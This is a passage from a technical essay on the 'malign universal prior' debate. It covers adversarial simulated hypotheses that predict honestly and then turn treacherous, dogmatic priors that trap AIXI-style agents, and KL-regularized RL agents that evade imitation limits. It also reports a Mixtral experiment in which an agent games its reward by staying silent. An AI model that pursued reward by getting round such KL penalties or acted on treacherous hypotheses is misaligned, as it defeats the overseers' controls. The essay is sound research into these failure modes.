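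The third program needs only some laws, a starting state and a rule for reading the output. Xu's example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by a fixed rule. Programmers have written it in as little as 6 bytes. Xu allows 8 bytes for a starting pattern from which intelligent life evolves and 2 for a rule such as "read this cell at these intervals", for a total of about 16 bytes, with a plausible range of 10 to 1,000. The 8-byte estimate is the least certain, since nobody has shown that a pattern that small leads to intelligent life.

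The inhabitants evolve, so the program doesn't describe them. They may discover that their universe has a very short program, and that people elsewhere might use Solomonoff's prior to make decisions. If they predict those people's data correctly for long enough, their program gains posterior weight. They can then make a false prediction that leads someone to, say, build a machine that serves the inhabitants' goals.

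This program can compete with the honest one because it needs fewer bits to specify where the data comes from. Suppose our universe has 10^30 places from which the data might come, and 10^12 of them feed important decisions. The honest program needs about 100 bits to specify one of the 10^30 places. The inhabitants of the other universe care only about the 10^12, and specifying one of those takes about 40 bits. The adversarial program is therefore shorter overall if the rest of it is less than about 60 bits longer than the rest of the honest program.

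Xu's own estimates give a smaller saving. The inhabitants can ignore learners whose choice of universal computer makes the inhabitants' universe look complicated, which might leave between one in a million and one in a billion learners. If one decision in a thousand is important, the two factors together save 30 to 40 bits. Xu adds that the argument requires only one simple universe whose inhabitants want to influence ours, even if most civilizations do not want to.

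### Comparing the code lengths

Cole Wyeth's *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025) quotes a comparison by Wei Dai, another participant in the debate. Wei Dai supposes that the two universes have the same laws of physics P and differ only in how they start. Write K(a | b) for the number of bits it takes to describe a to someone who already has b. The two programs then have lengths

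honest: K(P) + K(our start | P) + K(pointer to our planet | P, our start)

simulated: K(P) + K(their start | P) + K(pointer to the simulation | P, their start)

The program needs no extra code for the other civilization, its computers or its plan, because the laws and the starting state produce them. The two programs differ in length only because of their starting states and pointers, and neither is obviously longer.

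Wei Dai also supposes that the other civilization runs a trillion simulations, each with about the same weight as the real planet, so that together they far outweigh it. Wyeth denies that running a trillion simulations makes their total weight a trillion times larger. Picking out one of a trillion similar simulations takes about 40 bits, which divides the weight of each by a trillion and leaves the total about the same as for a single simulation.

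Having many simulations is mainly a danger to an agent that uses the mixture. If Wei Dai is right, the real planet might hold only a trillionth of the total weight and still be the MAP model, because it only needs more weight than any single simulation. A MAP agent is in danger from a single simulation that is especially easy to specify.

Wyeth used to think this was not an attack, because if a learner with a good prior concludes that it is probably in a simulation, perhaps we should conclude the same. Wyeth's view changed because Solomonoff induction doesn't assume that it is running on a computer inside the universe it is predicting. Its prior allows for the data coming from inside a star or from a cloud of dust. The honest hypothesis therefore needs extra bits to specify that the data come from a sensor on an inhabited planet. The simulation hypothesis needs far fewer extra bits for this,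 because the inhabitants of the simulating universe only care about influencing decision-makers. But we already know that anything making predictions about our universe is part of it, so we shouldn't favor the simulation hypothesis for explaining why the data come from such a place.

Wyeth still doubts that the attack would work, because it depends on several conditions. The other universe has to be simple and evolve intelligent life by itself, since a program that described intelligence directly could use the description to find our planet and leave the other universe out. Life has to appear fairly early, since a pointer to a very late time might be long. The inhabitants must care a lot about universes they can't otherwise reach, have enough computing power to simulate them, and perhaps coordinate with rival civilizations. Our own universe has to be computable and preferably simple, or they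 would have too many candidates to simulate. The learner also has to be able to work out what the inhabitants want.

Each condition reduces the number of bits saved. If one civilization in a thousand meets a condition, that condition removes about 10 bits, so six such conditions would cancel the 60-bit saving in the example above.

Wyeth also expects the adversarial hypothesis to lose weight over time, because the adversary has to intervene at moments that are simple to describe. Such moments become rarer, and each one that passes without an intervention counts against the hypothesis. The decline could still take many years. Wei Dai replies that the civilization could stop each simulation soon after intervening and use the computers to start another from an untouched copy, which would keep the total weight up. Wyeth guesses that the prior probably isn't malign in practice.

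### What the inhabitants could control

A reply to Christiano, *Response to "What does the universal prior actually look like?"*, questions whether the inhabitants could send a message at all, since they cannot learn from observation which part of their world the program reads. In the post's example, each of the machine's 80 output instructions might write a 0, write a 1 or do nothing. That leaves 3^80 possibilities, and the inhabitants have no evidence for any of them.

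Christiano answered that they don't need to know. They could put the same message in the highest-energy events in their universe, in gigantic structures and in a quadrillion cameras at once. The chance that a program reads any of these may be tiny, but it only has to be higher than the chance that a program reads one particular camera on Earth, which nobody built to be easy to find.

The critic then estimated how much each step lowers the hypothesis's probability, and compared the total reduction with that for an honest program that also concentrates on important decisions but contains no agents.

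| Part of the program | Best guess (bits) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Agents with goals evolve | 18 | 10–50 |
| The output has not started before they act | 18 | 10–30 |
| They guess correctly how to control it | 40 | 18–150 |
| They decide to imitate important data | 15 | 8–35 |
| They turn treacherous | 5 | 1–12 |
| Total for the adversary | 96 | |
| Honest program that selects important data directly | 30 | 18–100 |

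On the best guesses, the honest program is 66 bits shorter. The critic later lowered the 40-bit estimate to 25, which reduces the gap to 51 bits. But if every estimate is at the low end of its range, the adversary takes only 47 bits, and the honest program could take as many as 100. Christiano thought it very likely that the simplest pattern a civilization could engineer takes fewer bits to specify than a predictor worth influencing. These estimates are guesses about universes nobody has examined, and they are too uncertain to show which program is shorter.

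Another difficulty is that no program can compute Solomonoff's prior exactly. nostalgebraist (2024), in *Am I confused about the "malign universal prior" argument?*, suspects that the argument has a gap its critics have mostly missed. The inhabitants of a computable universe can only approximate the prior they want to influence. If that approximation has to include simulated civilizations, those civilizations need an even cruder approximation, and so on. Nobody has shown that these approximations converge on one the inhabitants could use.

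### How far the danger depends on the environment

One reply is that, with enough data, the Solomonoff mixture is guaranteed to predict as well as any computable predictor in any computable world, so an adversarial hypothesis that keeps making serious errors will lose its weight. The guarantee fails if the world reacts to the learner. Someone could run a copy of the learner, see what it is about to predict, and arrange for the opposite to happen. Solomonoff induction is not computable, so a world that contains it isn't computable either and falls outside the guarantee. On this view, malign hypotheses matter only in environments where Solomonoff induction already fails, and a better theory of learners that are part of their world would deal with both problems.

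This seems right about the long run, but the guarantee still allows the few badly timed errors described in the previous section. So the danger also depends on whether the learner gets feedback on its important decisions in time to use it.

In a review of Xu's post, Vanessa Kosoy says she thinks the problem is much more general than Solomonoff's prior. In her view, it arises for any learner that prefers simple explanations, can reason about what other civilizations would do, and has hypotheses that refer directly to its own observations. Such hypotheses need "bridge rules" to connect the physical world to the learner's data, and the simulated hypothesis saves bits on these rules. In the discussion under Cohen's post, Kosoy sketched a prior that allots a large fixed number of bits to bridge rules, so that shortening them would not make the simulated hypothesis more probable. Christiano replied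 that this is only one of several ways a prior could be predictably bad, and that an attacker could exploit any that remained.

Simulating a civilization takes a very long time, so a prior that penalizes slow programs makes hypotheses that do this less probable. In the speed prior, for example, doubling a program's running time lowers its probability as much as adding one bit to its length. Demski doubts that this is enough. If a system has to run for years anyway, a treacherous program can spread its calculations over those years and stay within any reasonable time limit.

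David Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, gives a thought experiment that barely involves Solomonoff's prior. People must decide whether to fight an alien civilization or give in to its demands, and they ask an honest, superintelligent oracle whether their president will approve of each choice ten years later. By any normal calculation they should fight. But the oracle reasons that simulating one oracle at one crucial moment takes few resources, so there are probably far more simulated oracles than real ones. It concludes that it is probably in a simulation and that the simulators' values are probably closer to the aliens' than to ours. It therefore predicts that the president will approve of giving in, because that is what the simulators would show it.

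Matolcsi thinks the main mistake was to ask for a probability without considering the stakes. Suppose there is a 99.9 per cent chance that the oracle is in a simulation, but a decision in the real world affects a million times as much. The real case then has a weight of 0.001 × 1,000,000 = 1,000, against about 1 for the simulated one, so people should act as if the world were real. In this version, the simulation hypothesis is probable because the simulators run many simulations, whereas in the Solomonoff version they may need only one, in a place that is very simple to describe. The Solomonoff version is the one that threatens a MAP agent. Matolcsi doubts that either version matters in practice, at least in the medium term.

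### Must an adversary contain the honest model?

Suppose a program predicts correctly for N steps and then starts making false predictions. If a separate instruction causes the false predictions, deleting it leaves a shorter program that predicts the first N steps equally well, so this kind of adversary can never be the MAP model. Xu replies that the false predictions need not come from a separate instruction. The program may only describe a universe whose inhabitants decide to predict well first and lie later.

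Michael Cohen made a stronger version of the objection in the discussion under his post. He argued that even an intelligent adversary has to compute the truth before deciding when to depart from it. The part of its program that computes the truth would be an honest model if it ran alone, and Cohen expected that part to be shorter than the whole program. So his best guess was that the shortest honest model is shorter than the shortest effective adversary.

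Christiano replied that part of a program can be longer than the program itself, because a short program can search for a long one and then run it. If the truth is a simulation of a person, describing that person in detail might take far more bits than writing a program that works out the description.

Cohen could answer that we should copy the search without the agent that runs it. Christiano regarded this step as the heart of the problem. To see why it is hard, suppose that it takes 100 bits to describe a universe and 20 more to describe where its inhabitants write their messages. The inhabitants also keep their honest forecast on a computer that they haven't made easy to find. A program could get the truth by reading that computer, but if pointing to it takes 100 bits, the honest program is 200 bits long and the adversary is 120. The adversary is therefore 80 bits shorter than any program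 that extracts the honest model it contains.

Christiano thought Cohen was clearly wrong in the limit of unrestricted search, where simple universes full of agents are available. He thought Cohen was probably wrong for smaller models too, but wanted someone to study that case more carefully. Cohen wasn't convinced that a model could include the agents without meaningful extra complexity. Both agreed that if Cohen is right, the simplest model would be safe and the problem would need no further solution.

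Cohen also tried to show that Christiano's view leads to a regress. Suppose an adversary A gets more weight than the truth T on data that T produced. If A had produced the data instead, A would be the truth, and the same reasoning suggests that another adversary, B, should beat it. Christiano saw no reason for this to happen twice. A wins by replacing the learner's poor prior with a better one and using that to find T faster, and B would have no comparable improvement to make. This answers the regress, but it also makes the threat depend on how much the learner's prior could be improved.

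Demski doubts that anyone can prove an honest hypothesis will be the shortest. An adversarial hypothesis needs a description of goals and planning, but any model of a world full of people needs one too, and the adversary may be able to reuse it.

Demski also points out that Occam's razor is too weak to justify a MAP agent's reliance on a single hypothesis. Even with a good prior and a realizable problem, it supports believing only that one of the shortest hypotheses is true, not that the shortest one is. If the shortest hypothesis has 5 per cent of the posterior weight, it is 95 per cent likely to be false by the learner's own probabilities. This usually matters little, because the leading hypothesis is wrong only in small ways, but it matters much more if the hypotheses near the top include adversaries.

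### From one shorter adversary to 2^100

Christiano considered it quite plausible that the lengths of the shortest honest model and the shortest adversary differ by 100 bits. If the models are a trillion bits long, that is one part in ten billion, and a smaller difference would be surprising. As the previous section noted, padding an adversary that is 100 bits shorter than the true model produces around 2^100 adversaries that are shorter than the true model.

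Padding increases the number of adversaries much more than their total weight. There are 2^k ways to add k bits, but each resulting program has only 2^(−k) of the original's weight, so together they weigh no more than the original. The shortest adversary alone has 2^100 times the weight of the truth. It is therefore the MAP model, and the truth makes up less than one part in 10^30 of the mixture, so in this case neither acting on the MAP model nor acting on the full posterior is safe.

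If the extra bits do nothing, all the copies fail together. If the bits set the date on which each adversary lies, the copies fail one at a time, and the earlier bounds allow a MAP agent up to about 2^100 errors, compared with about 100 for a learner that follows the majority of the weight. Even the smaller bound offers little protection if the first error is catastrophic.

In the same discussion, Christiano gave a significant probability to adversaries outweighing the truth by a factor of 2^100 or more. Kosoy was more optimistic. She argued that if a prior unduly favours some kind of universe, attackers who evolved in such universes will tend to share the bias, so they will aim at other universes of that kind and be less of a threat to ours.

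### How the encoding decides the MAP model

As in the weather example earlier, the MAP model depends on what counts as one hypothesis. Suppose an honest hypothesis has a weight of 0.4, and an adversarial one, with a weight of 0.6, falsely predicts that an event will happen on one of the next six days, each equally likely. The adversarial hypothesis is the MAP model. If we split it into six hypotheses, one for each day, each has a weight of 0.1, and the honest hypothesis becomes the MAP model, although the learner's beliefs about the future haven't changed.

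| How the adversary is written | MAP model | MAP forecast of the false event tomorrow | Mixture forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hypothesis, date unknown | Adversary | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| Six hypotheses, one per date | Honest | 0 | 0.10 |

Wyeth does the same when describing the simulation argument, treating many hypotheses, each with a definite date for the simulators' intervention, as one hypothesis with an unknown date. Splitting the honest hypothesis instead, for example by details that haven't mattered yet, would help the adversary.

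Even under Solomonoff's prior, which hypothesis is most probable can depend on how hypotheses are weighted. Leon Lang's *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* compares weighting each hypothesis by its shortest program with weighting it by the chance that a random program produces it. A hypothesis with many long programs and no short one may get much more weight under the second method. The two methods give the same mixture up to a constant factor, but the weights they give to individual hypotheses have no fixed relation. A MAP agent could therefore follow an honest hypothesis under one method and an adversarial one under the other.

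The choice of universal computer causes a similar problem. When the weights come from shortest programs, changing the computer changes each weight by at most a constant factor, which theorists often ignore. Suppose the factor is 2^100. The mixture's total log loss over all time then rises by at most 100 × ln 2, or about 69, but a MAP agent can end up acting on an adversarial hypothesis that had been 100 bits behind. More data won't correct this as long as the honest and adversarial hypotheses make the same predictions.

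*The Wrong Razor* (2026) shows that, for a finite list of hypotheses, any prior that gives every hypothesis some weight is within a factor of two of a simplicity prior for some code. Suppose someone wants to give the honest hypothesis a weight of 0.9 and the adversary 0.1. A code that spends 1 bit on the honest hypothesis and 4 on the adversary gives them weights of 1/2 and 1/16, both within a factor of two of the target. Another code would rank the adversary first. Simplicity therefore can't show that the honest hypothesis ranks first unless there is also a reason to prefer one code.

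Xu suggests using this freedom as a defence, by choosing the learner's universal computer according to very precise historical data that simulators would need a lot of computation to reproduce. Simulators would then not know which version of the prior to target, and would lose the 20 to 30 bits they gain by concentrating on learners whose computers favour them. Xu notes that this might fail against civilizations that can easily run precise simulations or that coordinate with one another.

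## Choosing actions with one model, a mixture or a random draw

In the earlier flood example, the learner evacuated and so never found out that the warning was false. An agent can likewise keep any wrong belief about an action it never tries, even if no adversary planted that belief.

Suppose an agent can play one of two machines at each step. Machine A always pays 0.5. The agent gives a weight of 0.4 to a "generous" hypothesis, under which machine B always pays 1, and a weight of 0.6 to an "empty" hypothesis, under which B always pays nothing. The generous hypothesis is true. The agent discounts rewards by a factor of 0.9 per step, so always playing A is worth 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5, and always playing B is worth 10.

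An agent that acts on the MAP model always plays A, because the most probable hypothesis is that B is empty and therefore worth zero. Both hypotheses predict A's rewards correctly, so playing A never changes their weights, and the agent never learns whether B is empty.

An agent that acts on the mixture can plan to learn. If it tries B once and then keeps the better machine, it gets 10 under the generous hypothesis and 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 under the empty one. The expected value is 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 4.5 = 6.7, which is more than 5, so it tries B and learns from that one try which hypothesis is true. The MAP agent can't reason this way, however far ahead it plans, because under its single model trying B would teach it nothing.

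However, the mixture agent explores only when it expects a net gain from doing so. If the generous hypothesis had a weight of 0.05, trying B would be worth 4.775, and the mixture agent would also play A forever. A posterior-sampling agent would draw the generous hypothesis about once in twenty draws and play B as soon as it did.

### What an agent learns from its own actions

Hutter's theorem that MDL's predictions converge in total variation has a corollary for agents. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every possible history, and its value is the expected sum of discounted future rewards. Hutter shows that for any fixed policy, the value computed from the MDL model converges to the true value with probability one. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ is the discount factor (0.9 in the example), then

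|estimated value − true value| ≤ D / (1 − γ)

where D is the total variation distance between the model's predictions and the truth. With γ = 0.99, values can be as high as 100, and a distance of 0.001 allows an error of at most 0.1.

Hutter warns that the result is weaker than it may appear, because following the policy with the highest estimated value is often a bad idea when that policy doesn't explore properly. Jan Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), proves the same convergence for the Bayes mixture, with the same limitation. Both kinds of agent learn the value of the actions they take, but may never learn the value of the alternatives. In the example, both value machine A correctly from the start, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that they will ever value B correctly.

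### AIXI

The best-known agent that acts on a mixture is AIXI, which Hutter introduced in 2000 as a model of a maximally intelligent agent. Its hypotheses are environments, each of which gives the probability of the next observation and reward after any action. AIXI considers every computable environment, weights them by simplicity as Solomonoff's prior does, and follows the policy π that maximizes

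V(π) = Σ w(ν | x) · V_ν(π), summed over all environments ν

where V_ν(π) is the policy's value in environment ν, given the history x. The agent has to choose one policy for all the environments at once. With the two machines, an agent that knew which hypothesis was true would get 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 5 = 7 on average. The mixture agent expects 6.7, and the missing 0.3 is the cost of finding out.

No computer can run AIXI exactly, but researchers hoped it would set a standard. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) recounts a conjecture that AIXI would converge to optimal behaviour in every computable environment, which Laurent Orseau refuted in papers from 2010 and 2013. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) traces the failure to discounting. An agent that values early rewards more has to start collecting them before it has explored enough, so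 it relies on its prior, and without exploration it doesn't correct the prior's biases. The mixture agent that gave the generous hypothesis only 5 per cent had the same problem.

### A prior that makes the agent follow any policy

Leike and Hutter also show how bad the effect of a prior can be. Take any computable policy π, however foolish, and an ordinary universal mixture ξ. Now define a new environment that behaves exactly like ξ as long as the agent follows π. After the first deviation, it gives zero reward for ever, which they call going to hell. The new prior gives this environment a weight of 1/2 and gives ξ a weight of ε/2, for some small ε. (AIXI's prior weights may add up to less than one.)

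While the agent follows π, the new environment and ξ give every observation the same probability. Bayes' rule therefore leaves their relative weights alone, and after rescaling they are

1/(1 + ε) for the punishing environment, and ε/(1 + ε) for ξ

With ε = 0.01, these are about 99 and 1 per cent. If values run from 0 to 1, any deviation is worth at most 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 1, or about 0.01. The agent therefore follows π whenever it expects π to be worth more than 0.01, even if another policy would earn nearly 1. It never tests the threat, because it could only do so by deviating from π.

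Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior. It still gives every computable environment some weight, and it would do little harm to a forecaster. The new mixture is always at least 0.005 times ξ, so its total log loss is higher by at most ln 200, or about 5.3. Changing the universal computer likewise raises a forecaster's total log loss by at most a constant. Leike and Hutter conclude that no such guarantee exists for AIXI.

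A dogmatic prior can keep AIXI stuck on any slot machine that pays something on average. In a task that rewards correct predictions of a bit sequence, it can hold AIXI to a policy that gets only every third bit right, which is worse than guessing. The punishment the agent expects for deviating has no effect if the agent cares only about the next reward, because it comes too late to matter.

Another of their priors makes every action look equally good to an agent with two possible actions and a lifetime of m steps. The universal computer first reads m random bits and uses them to decide at which steps to swap the two actions. When the agent averages over all possible bits, its choice of action makes no difference to what it expects.

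Leike and Hutter regard both universal computers as unnatural, and it is hard to imagine anyone choosing either by accident. I don't think this settles the matter, because hypotheses with their own goals might gain a large weight without anyone choosing them, as discussed in the previous section. Such a hypothesis would have good reason to predict ruin after any deviation, because the agent would then never deviate and test the prediction.

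John Aslanides shows this effect in a small simulation in *AIXIjs* (2017), a thesis on software for running such agents. He put a mixture agent in the corner of a maze and gave it a prior under which the neighbouring squares were very probably, but not certainly, traps. The agent would lose 5 points per step forever if it fell into a trap, and 1 point per step if it waited in the corner. The maze had no traps, but the agent stayed in the corner for the whole simulation.

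### Committing to a model and drawing one at random

An MDL agent picks one environment and acts as if it were true. Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017), in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, define it as the agent that always follows the best policy for the environment ν that minimizes

K(ν) − λ · log ν(x)

where ν(x) is the probability that ν gives to the observations and rewards so far, given the actions. With λ = 1 and logs to base 2, this is two-part MDL. As λ approaches zero, the agent uses the simplest environment that the data haven't ruled out completely. Aslanides and colleagues write that the chosen environment converges to the true one if the class contains it. Taken literally, this can't be right without exploration, since an MDL agent that starts with the empty hypothesis plays machine A for ever.

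An agent that commits to a single model can still learn to act well. Leike and colleagues cite a result by Tor Lattimore and Hutter on an MDL agent that occasionally takes a burst of random actions. In any countable class of deterministic environments, the fraction of time this agent spends on bad behaviour goes to zero.

Posterior sampling explores without any such addition. Leike and colleagues prove that it is asymptotically optimal in mean, meaning that the expected gap between the agent's value and the best possible value goes to zero. The proof requires only that the class of environments is countable and contains the true one.

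The proof uses the fact that the agent keeps drawing any environment that keeps its weight. Suppose an environment ρ always has a weight of at least 0.1. The agent then has at least a 1 per cent chance of drawing ρ twice in a row and following its best policy, π_ρ, the whole time. If ρ were wrong by D about the consequences of π_ρ, its predictions of the agent's overall behaviour would be wrong by at least 0.01 × D. But these errors go to zero as the agent learns from its own actions, so D must go to zero too. The true environment μ also keeps some weight, so ρ must become accurate about μ's best policy, π_μ, for the same reason. This gives

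V_μ(π_μ) ≈ V_ρ(π_μ) ≤ V_ρ(π_ρ) ≈ V_μ(π_ρ)

The left-hand side is the best possible value in the true environment, and the right-hand side is the value the agent gets there by following π_ρ. The middle inequality holds because π_ρ is the best policy in ρ. With the MAP agent and the two machines, the first step fails because the agent never follows the policy that is best under the true hypothesis.

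Convergence in mean still allows infinitely many serious mistakes, as long as they become rare enough. Leike and colleagues give an example in which a shortcut might open at any future time. The agent can never rule this out, so it keeps trying the shortcut for ever and loses a fixed amount each time. They left open whether any agent could avoid this in all computable environments. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) answered that an agent can if it looks only a bounded distance ahead. Their agent is more likely to explore when it expects to learn more from it.

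Exploration can also lose a lot of reward. Suppose 1,000 hypotheses have equal weight. Under all of them, a safe machine pays 0.999. There are 1,000 other machines, and under each hypothesis a different one of these pays 1 while the rest pay nothing. Over 1,000 plays, a mixture agent stays with the safe machine and earns a total of 1 less than it would have on the best machine. A posterior-sampling agent tries about 500 machines before it finds the best one, and so loses about 500. The MAP agent would do about as badly, since it also tests one hypothesis after another.

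### Threats and traps under the three rules

Agents using the three rules respond differently to a threat like the one in the dogmatic prior. Suppose there are only two hypotheses. Under one, any deviation from π leads to zero reward forever, while under the other, deviating is worth 0.9. The table shows what each agent does.

| Value of π | Weight of the threat | MAP model | Mixture | Posterior sampling |
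|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.47 | Deviates | Follows π | Deviates with chance 0.53 per draw |
| 0.1 | 0.60 | Follows π | Deviates | Deviates with chance 0.40 per draw |
| 0.5 | 0.99 | Follows π | Follows π | Deviates with chance 0.01 per draw |

The MAP agent's choice depends only on which hypothesis has more weight. The mixture agent also considers how much it could lose, so a threat needs more weight to keep it on a poor policy. Posterior sampling always deviates eventually, after about a hundred draws on average even in the last row. If the threat is false, that single deviation refutes it.

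If the threat is true, the same deviation is disastrous. Leike and colleagues point out that asymptotic optimality gives an agent no reason to avoid traps, because once it is in one, every action is equally bad and so counts as optimal. An asymptotically optimal agent even has to explore the traps, since one of them might contain something valuable. Leike and Hutter make the same objection to an agent of Lattimore's that adds bursts of exploration to AIXI, because it has to take actions that it estimates are very likely to be dangerous. Leike and colleagues do prove that the average reward lost to mistakes goes to zero, but only if the agent can always recover from them.

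Under posterior sampling, an adversarial hypothesis takes complete control with a probability equal to its weight. If an adversary with a weight of 0.001 keeps predicting correctly, it keeps that weight from draw to draw, and over 1,000 draws the agent has a 63 per cent chance of drawing it at least once. The agent then follows the adversary's policy for a whole effective horizon, which was 459 steps in the earlier example.

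If no loss can exceed L, the earlier bound implies that the same adversary can make a mixture agent lose at most about 0.001 × L under the other hypotheses. A posterior-sampling agent has a 0.001 chance of losing all of L. The expected loss from one draw is about the same, but if the loss is irreversible, the agent risks it again at every draw. Drawing a model at random is therefore a poor way to limit an adversary, although it is a good way to correct false beliefs about untried actions.

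### Experiments in a small maze

Aslanides and colleagues compared these agents in simulated mazes. Most runs used a grid of 10 × 10 tiles with one reward dispenser, which looked like any other empty tile. The agent started in the top left corner and could see only whether the four adjacent tiles were walls. It lost 1 point for each step on an empty tile and 10 for bumping into a wall. On the dispenser's tile, it received 100 points with probability 0.75 at each step. The results are averages over 50 runs for each agent.

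The agents used one of two model classes. In the simpler class, the agent knows the layout of the maze, and each hypothesis places the dispenser on a different tile. In the other class, the agent has to learn separately what is on each tile. The mixture agent explored more with this second class. The conference paper reports that it also earned significantly more, whereas *AIXIjs* reports that it earned considerably less because it had more to learn.

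None of the 50 posterior sampling runs found the dispenser in the first 50 steps. After drawing a hypothesis, the agent walks to the tile where that hypothesis places the dispenser and waits there until the next draw, even though four steps without a reward are enough to rule the tile out with over 99 per cent confidence. It also does nothing useful if the tile is beyond its planning horizon, which was usually only six steps. Planning with one model takes much less computation than planning with the mixture, and the performance gap between the two agents narrowed when both had a tenth of a second per action.

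The MDL agent's results depended on whether the dispenser was reliable. When the dispenser gave a reward every time, the MDL agent clearly beat the mixture agent. The hypotheses were about equally complex, so the experimenters ranked them by tile position, starting from the agent's corner. The MDL agent therefore searched the nearby tiles in order. The mixture agent gave all tiles equal weight and often went deep into the maze before properly searching the area near the start. The difference in results therefore reflects the two priors more than the choice between committing to one model and averaging over many.

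With the unreliable dispenser, *AIXIjs* reports that the MDL agent failed completely. Its first hypothesis was that the dispenser was on the starting tile. Each step without a reward multiplied that hypothesis's weight by 0.25, but the agent was only allowed to drop a hypothesis whose weight had reached zero. It stayed in the corner for all 200 steps. (The thesis notes that in a longer run the computer would eventually round the weight down to zero and set the agent free.)

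An agent that used the MAP model would not have stayed. Each step without a reward adds two bits to the first hypothesis's code length and none to its rivals', so a slightly more complex rival would become the MAP model after a step or two. The agent that stayed failed because it waited for its hypothesis to be refuted with certainty, which corresponds to a λ of zero. Ordinary two-part MDL doesn't wait for certainty.

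The planner also affected the results. Agents that ignored reward and sought surprising observations earned more than the mixture agent, because the dispenser was the only unpredictable thing in the maze. Aslanides could not explain why the mixture agent did so much worse and left this as an open problem. The experiments show how each agent goes wrong, but I wouldn't use them to rank the agents.

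### Staying close to a Bayesian imitator

Developers can limit how an agent pursues reward by requiring it to behave much like a policy they trust. They often fine-tune language models this way. They first train a base model to predict what people write, then use reinforcement learning to train it to earn reward, with a penalty on the KL divergence from the original base model. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this approach may fail when the base model is a Bayesian mixture and the agent is a strong optimizer.

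If the base model assigns probability p to a course of action, an agent that always takes it has a KL divergence of ln(1/p) nats from the base model. With a budget of 10 nats, an agent can always take a course of action that has a one in 22,000 chance under the base model. If that chance is zero, no finite budget is enough.

An imitator can be accurate and still give some probability to actions its demonstrator would never take. Suppose an excellent imitator gives one such action a probability of 0.001. An agent that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the demonstrator. Bayesian learning keeps the imitator close to the demonstrator in the sense that the imitator gives reasonable probability to what the demonstrator does. It doesn't guarantee that the demonstrator would take every action to which the imitator gives some probability.

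The main theorem uses a construction much like the dogmatic prior. It relies on a simple event E that has never happened, such as the calendar reaching the year 2050. Each hypothesis about the demonstrator has a twin that makes the same predictions until E happens, then predicts that the demonstrator will follow a policy that earns nearly the maximum reward. The twin's program needs extra code to recognize E, compute the reward and search for the policy. If this code takes Δ bits, the twin has at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the original, and this ratio stays the same until E happens.

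Together, the twins therefore make up at least 2^(−Δ) of the mixture. An agent that waits for E can then follow the high-reward policy for any length of time with a total KL divergence of about Δ bits. If Δ is 60, sampling actions from the imitator would produce this behaviour less than once in 10^18 attempts, yet the agent can make it certain with a KL divergence of about 42 nats. A limit of 0.01 nats per word would allow that after 4,200 words. Hypotheses with so little weight hardly matter in an ordinary forecast, but an optimizer can search for them, and the KL divergence needed to act on them grows only with the logarithm of their improbability.

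Cohen and colleagues assume that near-maximal reward is dangerous, because a capable agent might get it by taking control of the reward itself. More training data barely helps. As more events occur in the data, the simplest event that has never happened becomes more complex, but they prove that this complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

A limit on total variation distance would be worse than one on KL divergence. With a limit of 0.01, the agent could move 1 per cent of its probability onto the highest-reward plan, even if the base model considers that plan impossible. Cohen and colleagues show that only actions that maximize expected reward gain probability under such a limit, even if the imitation is perfect.

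Using only the MAP model as the base would exclude the twins, because each is longer than its original and has predicted no better. If the MAP model assigns the dangerous plan zero probability, the penalty blocks the plan completely. But this protection depends on one model being right about what people would do in a situation nobody has seen, and that model could itself be adversarial.

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on Mixtral, an open language model. An agent played a teacher talking to a student, played by Mixtral. Another program scored how positive the student's replies were, from 0 to 1, and this score was the agent's reward. Mixtral was also the base model, and the agent had a fixed budget of 10 or 20 nats for a conversation of 256 tokens (words or parts of words).

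With a budget of 20 nats, the agent playing the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then usually said nothing either, and an empty reply earned a neutral 0.5. The agent used much of its budget on the first few silences. After those, Mixtral gave further silence a high probability, so staying silent used very little more. With 10 nats, the agent also tended towards silence but kept the student silent less reliably. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly ignores remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you". GPT-3.5 rated the original model's teaching above the 20-nat agent's in 89 per cent of transcript comparisons.

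Lengthening the conversations without raising the budget lowered the divergence per token but did not make the silences less frequent. This supports the advice to watch total divergence rather than divergence per token.

The experiment doesn't confirm the whole theorem. The theorem's argument requires behaviour that is simple because it maximizes reward, and Cohen and colleagues accept that silence is simple for other reasons. Mixtral is also not an explicit Bayesian mixture, and it may have continued the silences because it tends to continue any repetitive text, not because it was uncertain about the teacher. The result does show that, within a fairly tight budget, an agent can turn a good imitator towards behaviour that its demonstrators would hardly ever show. The proposed remedy is a pessimistic imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any leading hypothesis gives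 it.

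## Asking for help when the leading hypotheses disagree

A learner that can ask a person questions doesn't have to rely on either the MAP model or the mixture. It can act alone while its leading hypotheses agree, and ask the person what to do when they disagree. As long as one of the leading hypotheses predicts correctly, a false prediction from an adversarial hypothesis then leads to a question instead of a harmful action. The more often the hypotheses disagree, the more of the person's time this takes.

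### The imitation learner

Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Neel Nanda develop this idea in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* for a learner that imitates a person, whom they call the demonstrator. Each hypothesis gives the probability of each action the demonstrator might take next, whatever has happened so far. The environment never resets, so there is no practice period in which mistakes cost nothing. At each step, the learner does the following:

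1. It ranks the hypotheses by posterior weight and keeps those that pass a threshold. A hypothesis passes if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and every hypothesis ranked above it, where α is a number below one that the developers choose.
2. For each action, it finds the lowest probability that any kept hypothesis gives, and takes the action with that probability.
3. With whatever probability is left over, it queries. The demonstrator then chooses the action, and the learner updates its weights on that choice.

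The learner doesn't update on its own actions, because they provide no evidence about the demonstrator. At most 1/α hypotheses can pass the threshold, so with α = 0.05 the learner never has to compare more than 20.

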